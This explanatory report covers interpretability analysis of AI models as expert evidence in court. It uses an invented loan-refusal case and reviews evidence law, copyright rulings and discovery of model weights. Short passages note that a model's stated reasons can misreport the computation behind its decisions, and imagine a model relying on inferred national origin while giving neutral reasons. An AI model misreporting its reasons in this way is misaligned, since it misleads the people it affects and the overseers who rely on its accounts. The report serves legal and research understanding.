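# Interpretability Analysis of AI Models as Expert Evidence in Court

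## What interpretability methods measure and what courts ask of an expert

Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside an AI model produce its behaviour. Most people in the field want to understand, monitor or control models, but courts may come to use their methods too. When someone loses a job or is refused a loan because of a model's output, the two sides in a lawsuit can disagree about why the model produced it. An expert who has examined the inside of the model could perhaps tell the judge and jury. How far this is possible depends on what the methods measure and on the rules that decide which experts a jury may hear.

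In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications. The model refuses one applicant, who sues. The applicant claims that the model inferred national origin from the application and used it in the decision, which US law forbids. The lender says that the applicant's debts were too high. No loan officer made the decision, so there is no one who can testify about why they refused the loan.

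### One application, followed through the model

Suppose the application contains the sentence "I send money to my family in Manila every month" and the text given to the model ends with "Decision:".

The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. It then swaps each token for a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer computes new lists from the old ones by multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. One part of a layer, called attention, mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so the numbers at "month" can depend on "Manila", and those at "Decision:" can depend on the whole application.

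The weights are the numbers that the model's layers multiply by. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs, so the model uses the same weights for every applicant. The activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer while processing a particular text. They differ from one application to the next and normally disappear after the run unless someone saves them.

After the last layer, the software turns the activations at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

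$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take invented numbers, and pretend that only two tokens are possible: "Refuse" scores 2 and "Approve" scores 1. At a temperature of 1, "Refuse" has a probability of 73%. At a temperature of 0.5 it has 88%. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

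Sampling complicates the question "why did the model refuse?" At a temperature of 1, the same application with the same weights would come out as an approval in about 27 runs out of 100. An expert can try to explain why "Refuse" had a probability of 73%. Why the draw then fell on "Refuse" has no explanation beyond chance. (Many operators set the temperature at or near zero, so that the likeliest token nearly always wins, and then this matters much less.)

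When a model is asked why it refused, it produces its stated reason the same way it produced the refusal, one token after another. Nothing in that process ensures that the reason matches the computation that led to the refusal.

### Why nobody can read the reason off the weights

If a programmer had written the lender's system by hand, an expert could look in the source code for the line that compares debts with income. The programmer would probably have given the variables sensible names.

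A language model's source code specifies only the multiplications the model performs. The code would be the same if the model had learned to refuse every applicant born in March. What the model has learned about whom to approve or refuse is stored in its weights, which number in the billions and have no labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the model learns. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model predicts its training examples better or its answers score higher, and nobody decides what a given weight is for.

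Researchers often compare interpreting a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, a comparison that *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces to a 2021 paper. The task is harder than the comparison suggests because a trained model, unlike most compiled programs, never had source code. A single neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) also often responds to several unrelated things, so an expert can't expect to find one that stands for national origin and check whether it was active.

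Models also solve problems in ways people don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small model that learned a form of addition using Fourier transforms, a method researchers recognised only afterwards. They also mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The fish example is closer to the loan case, because it shows that a model can reach its answer through something that merely tends to accompany what it is meant to detect, as money sent to Manila tends to accompany a Filipino background.

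### Four ways of looking inside

In probing, a researcher labels many texts, for instance by the writer's national origin, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's activations on each text. The probe can then use the model's activations on a new text to estimate whether the label applies.

Attribution takes one text and one output, such as this application and the token "Refuse", and assigns a number to each part of the text. In an invented example, the debt figure might get a share of 0.5 and "Manila" 0.3.

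In circuit analysis, a researcher runs a model on texts that call for one narrow behaviour, usually altering some of the activations to see whether the output changes. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that nearly reproduces the whole model's performance on that task.

The newest of the four is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a description in ordinary words. A second model then rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the description is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

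An expert who has any of these outputs, such as a probe's estimate or a list of shares, still has to argue from it to a reason, such as "the model refused because of national origin". That argument can fail even if the measurement is sound. A probe finds a correlation, which shows that the activations carry information about national origin but not that the model used it. Text descriptions look most like reasons, but they can be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them.

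The term "mechanistic interpretability" can be misleading. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that in the narrow sense, the term means work that establishes causes, but many researchers now use it for any inspection of a model's internals. A lawyer who hears an expert call an analysis mechanistic should ask whether the expert changed anything in the model and observed the effect.

### What an expert witness may do

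Most witnesses may tell a court only what they saw, heard or did, and opinions that come from everyday reasoning. Under the drafting committee's notes to the federal rules of evidence, which appear alongside *Rule 702* in the U.S. Code (2023), a lay witness with the right experience may say that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes points to a fractured skull. Similarly, a clerk at the lender could describe how the refusal reached the applicant, but would have to qualify as an expert to tell the jury what a pattern of activations means.

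An expert may give opinions that require specialist reasoning, including opinions about events the expert did not witness. Under Rule 703, an opinion may rest on material that the jury could not otherwise see if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. The side that calls the expert may show the jury that material only if its value in judging the opinion substantially outweighs the prejudice it would cause. An expert does not need a licence, since knowledge, skill, experience, training or education can each qualify a witness. The committee's examples include landowners who testify to the value of land.

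Experts may teach the jury general principles, such as how blood clots, without giving an opinion on the case. In the loan case, an expert could explain only what tokens and sampling are.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony in federal courts. A qualified witness may testify as an expert if the side offering the testimony shows the judge that, more likely than not:

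- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the expert has enough to go on, which the rule calls "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced the testimony; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them to what happened in this particular dispute.

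An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 added the words "more likely than not". In its 2000 notes, the committee had already placed the burden on the side offering the testimony. But many judges had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly. The committee called such rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules and wanted to stop them.

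The amendment also reworded condition (d), so that judges would check whether an expert's conclusion goes beyond what the method can support. The committee was particularly concerned with forensic witnesses. In its note, it tells them to avoid claims of absolute certainty where a method is subjective, and tells judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where they can. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic science for the president's council of science advisers, had earlier asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note on forensic reliability. Capra said no, because notes may only explain real changes to the text.

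Rule 702 does not define "reliable". For that, judges start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision of 1993 about whether a drug for nausea in pregnancy had caused birth defects. The Court gave trial judges the job of keeping unreliable science from the jury, and suggested that they consider:

1. whether anyone has tested the technique or theory, or could test it;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
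3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use; and
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Judges may give these Daubert factors different weights, skip those that don't fit and add others, and there is no fixed threshold for passing. They often add the question of whether the expert has dealt with the obvious alternative explanations.

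In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert. A tyre analyst had blamed a blowout on a defect after using a personal four-part test to rule out underinflation, even though parts of that test pointed to underinflation. The Court upheld the exclusion of the testimony and said that an expert must bring to court the same intellectual rigour as a practitioner in the field. After *Kumho Tire*, it makes little difference whether interpretability counts as science or as engineering.

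Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in *Daubert* that the majority was turning judges into "amateur scientists". Baker and Hobart (2025) take a milder view in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the federal courts' handbook on scientific evidence. They write that judges need to know which questions to ask but don't need to be coders. They also point out that there is little case law on AI so far, so courts will have to examine each system on its own facts instead of relying on precedent.

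### The Frye test in state courts

An applicant who sued in state court would face that state's rules of evidence, and some states keep an older test. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Most American courts adopted this test, and it dominated until *Daubert*. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a judge applying it could more or less count how many experts in the relevant field accepted the technique. Under *Daubert*, the judge must assess reliability personally and treat general acceptance as one factor among several.

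Illinois wrote its own Rule 702 to retain the *Frye* standard, as Illinois Courts explain. California applies a version known as Kelly-Frye, according to ALFA International's *Daubert Standard*. In New York, a judge first asks whether the field accepts the technique, then separately asks whether the expert used it properly in the case. New York Appellate Digest adds that the first question generally arises only for novel science. A technique a few months old could have excellent test results and still fail the *Frye* standard because too few experts in the field accept it.

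States are moving from *Frye* to *Daubert*. Maryland's highest court abandoned *Frye* in a lead-paint case, joining what Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* describes as a large majority of states. The distinction between *Frye* and *Daubert* states is not always sharp. According to NCJI's *Evidence Standards by State* (2024), Connecticut follows *Daubert*, but its courts still treat general acceptance as an important factor.

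### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's testimony (admissibility), and the jury decides how far to believe it (weight). In a civil case, these decisions are easy to confuse because the phrase "more likely than not" is used for both. A plaintiff must persuade the judge that the expert's opinion is more likely than not reliable, and to win must persuade the jury that the claim itself is more likely than not true. The first standard is lower, because a reliable method can still give a wrong answer in a particular case.

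If an expert has missed one study out of many but otherwise has an adequate basis, the omission affects the weight of the testimony, and the other side can raise it in cross-examination. An inadequate basis makes the testimony inadmissible, as in *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019). The experts in that case blamed a man's cancer on asbestos that his father had carried home on his work clothes, but neither had any information on how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work. An appeals court held that the basis was insufficient, and the claim never reached a jury.

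*Daubert* helped blur the line. The Court remarked that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the traditional means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". The remark applies only to testimony that has already met the conditions for admission, but the National Academies note that some readers took it to mean that judges should let shaky opinions in. Exclusion was still the exception when the committee reviewed the case law in 2000. If the applicant's expert and the lender's expert each use a reliable method and reach opposite conclusions about the refusal, the judge can admit both and let the jury decide which to believe.

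## Stating exactly what the expert is to prove

Two experts on the refused loan could both use sound methods and reach correct conclusions, but about different questions. One might show that the model's activations carried information about national origin, and the other that the applicant's work history accounts for the refusal. So each side first has to decide what its expert is to prove, and state it narrowly enough that a test could show it to be false.

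### The facts of the loan case

All the facts here are invented. The lender obtained a general-purpose language model from a developer and trained it further on 40,000 past decisions by its loan officers. Its application form does not ask about national origin. The applicant's form contains the sentence about sending money to Manila every month and the dates of two jobs with eight months between them. The lender first blamed the applicant's debts, but its records show that the model approved many people who owed as much. It now says the model rejected the application because of the gap in employment.

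The applicant says the refusal was due to inferred national origin and the lender says it was due to the employment gap, but the model could have given weight to both. The Manila sentence could also have mattered for an innocent reason, because money sent home every month is an expense and lenders may count expenses. If the model would have refused just as often had the family lived in Memphis, the sentence affected the decision for some reason other than national origin.

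An expert could make five claims about the model, listed here from the easiest to the hardest to prove:

1. The representation claim: while the model processed this application, its activations carried the information that the applicant is of Filipino origin.
2. The use claim: that information raised the probability of "Refuse" on this application.
3. The disposition claim: the model refuses applicants of apparent Filipino origin more often than otherwise similar applicants.
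4. The training claim: the lender's further training on past decisions produced that tendency.
5. The absence claim: the model has no such tendency, or no representation of national origin at all.

The applicant's expert would make some of the first four claims. The lender's expert might make the absence claim, or a use claim about the employment gap.

The expert's claim needs careful wording because explanations of models are easy to adjust after the fact. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the model, give a causal chain, and make predictions that could fail. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary. If an expert says "national origin" and, after a test fails, changes this to "something that goes with national origin",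 the explanation is too easy to vary. An explanation that looks right may also still be wrong. The paper describes two research groups whose accounts of the same model doing the same task both appeared valid but contradicted each other.

### What would make each claim true or false

The representation claim is true if the activations on this application show the same pattern that separates Filipino applicants from others across many applications, which a probe can test. To refute the claim, the lender's expert could collect applications that mention Manila but come from people of other origins, such as an American whose daughter works there. If the probe responds just as strongly to those, it has detected the place name rather than the applicant's origin. Even if proven, the claim shows little by itself, because a general-purpose model has processed so much text about the Philippines that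 its activations very likely carry such information anyway.

The use claim is true if changing the inferred origin, and nothing else, changes the probability of refusal, so the expert has to make that change and measure the result. The simplest test is to replace "Manila" with "Memphis" and run the model again. But the applicant's name, address and phrasing may also indicate origin, and editing all of them changes much else about the application. Patching can avoid this problem because the expert replaces activations and leaves the text alone. Attribution takes less compute and gives a rough indication of which activations matter. The claim fails if the probability does not change, and it is doubtful if replacing unrelated activations changes the probability just as much.

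One application cannot establish a disposition. The expert needs to test many pairs of applications that differ only in signs of origin, and to state the test conditions, such as the model's instructions and temperature. Equal refusal rates would refute the claim. A tendency that appears only under conditions the lender never used would also refute it for practical purposes. Proving a disposition does not prove the use claim, because a model that refuses Filipino applicants more often in general might have refused this one because of the employment gap alone.

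The training claim requires a comparison between the model before and after the training in question. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, made such a comparison for the way chatbots deny being conscious, using two families of small models whose developers had published intermediate versions and training texts. The standard denial was almost missing from the vast body of text used at first and common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Training on those dialogues made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, and a further stage, which rewarded preferred answers, suppressed claims to be conscious. Without the markers that normally set out a chat, most of this trained behaviour failed to appear, which is a good reason to write the conditions into any claim about a disposition. (Šekrst also concludes that these self-descriptions are no evidence of the states they describe,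 a problem that extends to a model's own account of its reasons.)

An expert in the loan case could run the developer's original model and the lender's version on the same pairs of applications. If the original already refused Filipino applicants more often by the same margin, the lender's training did not produce the tendency. If only the lender's version refuses them more often, the training did produce it, but the comparison does not show which of the 40,000 decisions were responsible. To find that out, the expert would have to retrain the model without the suspect decisions. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, lists the base model, saved training checkpoints and prepared training data among the things to look for. Developers of the largest models seldom publish these, so a claim about training will often depend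 on what the other side has kept.

The absence claim is the hardest to prove because, when a search finds nothing, the model may lack the representation or may encode it in a form the method cannot detect. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how reliably the method finds such representations when they are present, which an expert can measure on test models with a known answer. One positive finding by the other side can refute the claim. The lender would be unwise to assert that its model has no representation of national origin. It has a better chance of proving the narrower claim that signs of origin do not change the model's decisions by more than a small stated amount, which it can test directly.

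### Which claims answer which legal questions

A court decides whether a party has proved the elements of a legal claim, so an expert's finding about a model's representations or circuits helps only if it bears on one of those elements.

| Legal question | What someone has to show | Claims that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The lender treated the applicant worse because of national origin | Use; disposition as support; absence for the defence |
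| But-for causation | Without that factor, the outcome would have been different | Use |
| Design defect | In many US states, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Disposition and training |
| Developer's knowledge | The company knew, or should have known, of the problem | Disposition, together with the company's documents |
| Copying into weights | The weights contain a protected work | Representation, but of a work held in the weights; absence for the defence |

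The use claim fits but-for causation closely. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the US Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, and added that an event can have several but-for causes. An expert who patches a model does almost exactly that. If the model would have approved the loan without the inferred origin, and also without the gap, each is a but-for cause and the lender gains nothing by pointing to the gap. If either would have been enough alone, neither is a but-for cause, and a strict version of the test defeats the applicant. (Some laws ask for less. A US employee can win some remedies by showing that national origin was a motivating factor.)

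Sampling complicates this. Take the refusal probability of 73% from the earlier example, and suppose that it falls to 40% when the expert removes the inferred origin. Think of the software's random draw as a number from 1 to 100. With the inferred origin, any number up to 73 means refusal. Without it, only numbers up to 40 do. The inferred origin made the difference for the numbers from 41 to 73, which is 33 of the 73 refusals:

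$$\frac{0.73-0.40}{0.73}\approx 45\%$$

By this calculation, the applicant does not meet the "more likely than not" standard, although the model clearly used national origin. The applicant would succeed only if removing the inferred origin reduced the probability of denial to below 36.5%, half its original value. In toxic-exposure cases, some US courts similarly ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk of disease. The applicant's lawyer could reply that a fresh draw without the inferred origin would have produced an approval 60 times in 100. Which calculation is right depends on whether the law holds the random draw fixed, and an expert should give the court both. The difference between them mostly disappears at a temperature near zero.

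### Two courts on what weights contain

Judges in copyright cases have already had to decide what a model's weights contain. In November 2025, an English court and a German court ruled on this a week apart and reached answers that look opposite, though neither based its finding on interpretability analysis.

In the English case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the picture agency Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because its developer had copied Getty's photographs to train it. The judge accepted unchallenged expert evidence that one training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The experts also agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of billions of training images. The judge held that the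 model could not be an infringing copy because its weights had never contained a copy.

The comparison of sizes proves that the weights cannot hold every training image, but they could still hold some. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of some training images. This didn't matter in the case, because Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its works and nobody offered evidence that the model had memorised one. A defendant who cites *Getty* as proof that weights never store training data is therefore overstating what the case established.

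In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole training dataset and do not store particular texts. The court disagreed in its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), and accepted that a judge can find memorisation by comparing the original work with what the model produces from a simple prompt. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. The law firm CMS reports that the court found it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could reproduce them recognisably.

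That inference is strong, provided that the chatbot did not get the text from somewhere else, such as a web search. However, the absence of a work from a system's output does not show that it is absent from the weights. Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing images, and such a block changes what users can get out of a system without removing anything from the weights. The loan applicant cannot use GEMA's method, because a long lyric reproduced word for word identifies its source, while the model could have reached the single word "Refuse" in many ways.

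The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA alleged and proved memorisation of particular works and Getty did neither. Both rulings may still change on appeal. In a later High Court of Justice ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a pure question of law. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, the finding about what the weights contain could stand. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reported that the Munich judgment was not yet final and that an appeal seemed likely.

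Some copyright claims do not depend on the weights. In July 2026 the same Munich court, LG München I (2026), ordered the music generator Suno not to copy certain songs for training. A claimant can prove such copying from training records.

### Whether the model intended it

A court will rarely need an expert to say that a model intended to discriminate or deceive. A model cannot be a defendant, and when a legal claim requires a state of mind, it must be that of a person or a company. A design-defect claim is mainly about the product and the alternatives to it. US discrimination law does require intent when a lender is accused of treating people differently, but the intent must be the lender's, and there is little case law on whether a lender intends what its model does when nobody at the company knew. English law is less demanding about motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990),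 a case about free swimming for pensioners, the House of Lords asked only whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

The facts behind such a finding can still matter as evidence about the developer or the lender. Suppose an expert shows that the loan model regularly relies on inferred origin while giving neutral reasons for its refusals. The applicant can argue that a careful company would have run an ordinary test that would have revealed this, or that the company knew, if it did run the test and kept the results. Staeves and colleagues include audit and test results in their list for investigators, and for this purpose those results may be more useful than any new analysis of the weights.

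In *Getty*, the High Court judge examined what Stability knew and wanted, without needing to ask what Stable Diffusion itself intended. In case her reading of the law was wrong, she considered whether Stability had known the facts that would make the model infringing. She relied partly on internal chats, including one from June 2022 in which staff discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and expected copyright complaints. She also relied on the model's behaviour, reasoning that it could not have produced images with Getty watermarks unless its training data had included them. On a separate trade mark point, she found no basis for inferring that Stability wanted the watermarks to appear, and noted that the company had tried to filter them out for later versions.

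## Getting access to the model and replaying the disputed output

The applicant starts with a refusal letter and a copy of the application form. To test the disposition and use claims, the applicant's expert needs access to the lender's model, preferably including its activations, and to the exact text the model processed on the day of the refusal. The lender or the developer holds all of this, and neither has much reason to share it.

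### Relevance and proportionality

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other during discovery, the stage before trial. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance is a low bar, since a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. To decide proportionality, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. One refused loan may not involve much money, but the importance of discrimination as an issue and the applicant's lack of any other access to the model both favour disclosure.

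Developers guard source code much as they guard weights, so rulings on code suggest how a judge might treat a request for weights. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI give its source code to X Corp. and xAI, which had sued OpenAI and Apple over ChatGPT's exclusive place on the iPhone. The plaintiffs wanted the code to show that Apple could also have integrated xAI's chatbot, Grok. The judge held that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had shut Grok out unlawfully, and also held that a party must try less sensitive sources first. OpenAI had already produced technical documents about its programming interfaces.

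The relevance objection is weaker in the loan case because the model made the disputed decision, but the other objection would still apply. Before asking for the model's weights, the applicant should try test queries, logs and internal documents, and be able to explain why they were not enough.

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth is a closer comparison. The plaintiffs say the company used a tool called nH Predict to deny care to elderly patients. A magistrate judge granted part of their request for documents, according to Law360's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how the tool works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, but not the tool's data, rules or source code (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of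 Proof*, 2026).

No court in the cases that Cen and colleagues reviewed ordered a party to hand over a language model's weights. The closest case is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which Idaho had to disclose the weights of a tool that set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. The tool was a simple statistical formula of weighted variables and a constant, which an expert could check by hand. Idaho also had a constitutional duty to give people a fair procedure, which a private lender does not have. The case therefore shows that a court can order a party to disclose a model's weights, but it only weakly supports a request for the billions of weights in a language model.

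### Trade secrets and secure rooms

US law does not absolutely protect trade secrets from discovery. A judge can order their disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from copyright suits over books, sets three tiers of protection: confidential material, material for attorneys' eyes only, and source code. Litigants can start from a template, such as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, which also covers trade secrets.

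Reviewers usually have to travel to inspect the most sensitive material. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the agreed procedure was to inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer cut off from all networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* explains that most such protocols mirror those for reviewing source code, and reviewers may typically take notes and request printouts.

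A standalone computer is enough for an expert who only needs to read code, but an interpretability expert has to run the model, install research software and save large files of activations. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, more than many AI chips can hold in memory, so the expert needs a small cluster instead. The protective order also has to settle who may see the expert's work. If the developer's engineers can watch which activations the expert examines, the other side learns the expert's strategy long before the expert submits a report.

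An expert who works on the opponent's machines also risks losing that work. The New York Times and other newspapers spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of them. Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could not rely on it. OpenAI blamed improper handling of the system. An expert should insist that someone neutral keep daily copies of all scripts and results.

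Developers can object to the expert as well. In a ruling described by internetcases, the court kept a professor from seeing AI developers' most confidential material because the professor builds tools to "poison" or protect against AI training. The professor was not a commercial competitor, but the court found that the risk of competitive harm outweighed the plaintiffs' need for the testimony. Few people can do interpretability work on a large model, and any of them who also research attacks on models could face the same objection.

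Legal privilege is a separate obstacle that a protective order does not remove. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software rejected more than a hundred applications because of race, age and disability. Workday has withheld its internal bias audits, claiming that they are privileged because its lawyers directed them. A lender could make the same claim about its own tests for discrimination.

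### When the developer is not a party

If the lender downloaded the model, the weights are on the lender's servers and the applicant can ask for them in ordinary discovery. If the developer runs the model and the lender only sends it text, the lender has no weights to produce. The applicant must then subpoena the developer under Rule 45, which requires the applicant to avoid putting an undue burden on the developer.

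Judges tend to be more protective of companies that are not being sued. In September 2026, authors and publishers suing Meta tried to get evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about how well their models write, how they license books and what torrent software they had used. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that the judge refused all of these requests. The plaintiffs had not proved a link between other companies' models and Meta's defence, and their expert could test the torrent software without the companies' records. A loan applicant suing a lender would have a much stronger link to the model's developer, since the lender used the developer's model in its decision. The developer could still reply that the expert should test the lender's system instead.

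A vendor and its customer can also each point to the other. In *Mobley*, Workday says that the records of who applied for which job belong to the employers, and the employers have sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers hold the records. The loan applicant should therefore send requests to both companies at once, and ask the lender for its contract with the developer, which may give it a right to logs or audits. (In England, a judge can order disclosure by a non-party only if the documents are likely to help the applicant or harm another party's case, and if disclosure is necessary to decide the claim fairly or save costs.)

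### Evidence that only access would reveal

Cen and colleagues argue that claimants face a Catch-22, because a judge wants to know why access is necessary before ordering it, but the facts that would show this are inside the system. They call the result the "privatization of proof," in which a company controls the evidence and can also demand a justification that only that evidence could supply.

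Researchers found 24 criminal cases in which the defence sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a particular person. Courts refused in 21 of them. The legal standard for expert evidence made little difference. Courts applying *Frye* refused in 12 of 13 cases, and state courts applying *Daubert* refused in all three. In the only federal *Daubert* case, the court granted the request.

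Two of these cases, both in *Frye*-type states, show how judges can disagree. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, and the appeal court overturned the order. The defence had filed a declaration that showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, which patents and articles also described. The appeal court treated this as a reason the defence did not need the code. On that reasoning, an expert who competently explains a request for code weakens the request.

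In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure. The defence pointed to FST, another DNA program that uses the same kind of method as TrueAllele. An audit of FST's code had found that the program left out some of the DNA data. Nobody could have learned this from its documentation, and the auditors had the code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in an earlier case. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's maker or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. All the studies the prosecution cited predated the version of the program used in the case. The company had offered an inspection under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty. The court found that these terms would make meaningful review impossible.

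The 21 refusals in 24 are a poor guide to a loan applicant's chances, because all the cases concern one program, later judges relied on earlier rulings, and the disputes were about admitting evidence in criminal trials, not about ordinary civil discovery. Civil judges have sometimes recognised the Catch-22 and refused to enforce it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that authors could not prove Meta's fine-tuning datasets contained their books without having the datasets, and ruled that they only had to show that the search was worthwhile. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) notes that the judge ordered Meta to produce those datasets but not the far larger raw data behind them. However, the weights of a leading language model are worth far more than a DNA program's code, so a judge may be more careful with them.

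*Pickett* also suggests that evidence from a similar system could resolve the Catch-22. A loan applicant's expert could run paired applications through the developer's original model, if it is public. A gap in refusal rates there would give the judge a concrete reason to allow tests on the lender's version, though it would not prove anything about that version.

Cen and colleagues propose that judges use a three-part test:

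1. Compare what each side has, including computing power and expertise as well as the model and data. Stop if the requester can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. Work out the least access that would reproduce the elements of the legal claim, and use it as a baseline. Continue only if the requested access has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk:

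$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \ge \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

3. Let the company offer a substitute, provided that it is just as useful for what the requester wants to prove and has no worse a ratio. The company may even accept an adverse inference, which means that the jury may assume the missing evidence would have hurt it.

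For a discrimination claim, they suggest a baseline of query access, information about how the company uses the system, and possibly an anonymised sample of applications. They expect a request for the weights to fail the second step.

In a hypothetical example, query access is worth $100,000 to the applicant and carries an expected loss of $20,000 for the company, a ratio of 5. A copy of the weights is worth $300,000, but a leak would cost $100 million and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $1 million and the ratio is 0.3. If the expert instead works on the developer's own machines, the benefit falls slightly, to $250,000, and the expected loss drops to $40,000. The ratio is then 6.25, so this request passes.

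Real numbers would be hard to get. The developer knows most about how likely a leak is and how much damage it would do, so the second step would make the judge depend on the side resisting disclosure. The test is a proposal, not law, and would probably be more useful to a judge as a list of considerations than as a calculation.

### What each kind of access permits

Developers have serious objections to handing over weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for it and train away its safeguards, and a court cannot recall a leaked copy. Another objection is the cost of staff and chips, which may be needed for weeks. Developers can also offer substitutes, such as design documents, internal test results or supervised testing. Cen and colleagues agree that one kind of access can often replace another.

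The risk of theft, however, comes mostly from copying the model, so it is a much weaker argument against letting an expert use the model where it is already hosted.

| | Query access | Activation access on the developer's machines | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert can do | Send altered applications and record the outputs | Also read activations and, if the terms allow, replace them | Also retrain the model and use any software in private |
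| Claims the expert can test | Disposition; use, by editing the text | Also representation and use, by patching; absence, as far as the method can detect | The same; also training, with the original model and the training data |
| What the developer still controls | The model version and any filters | The software, the schedule and perhaps a view of the work | Very little |
| Main objection | Staff time | Computing cost and exposure of the design | Theft |

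An expert with query access can estimate the model's probabilities even if the system returns only "Refuse" or "Approve", by running each version of the application many times and counting the answers. Measuring a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 runs of each version. If the system also returns token probabilities, one run of each is enough.

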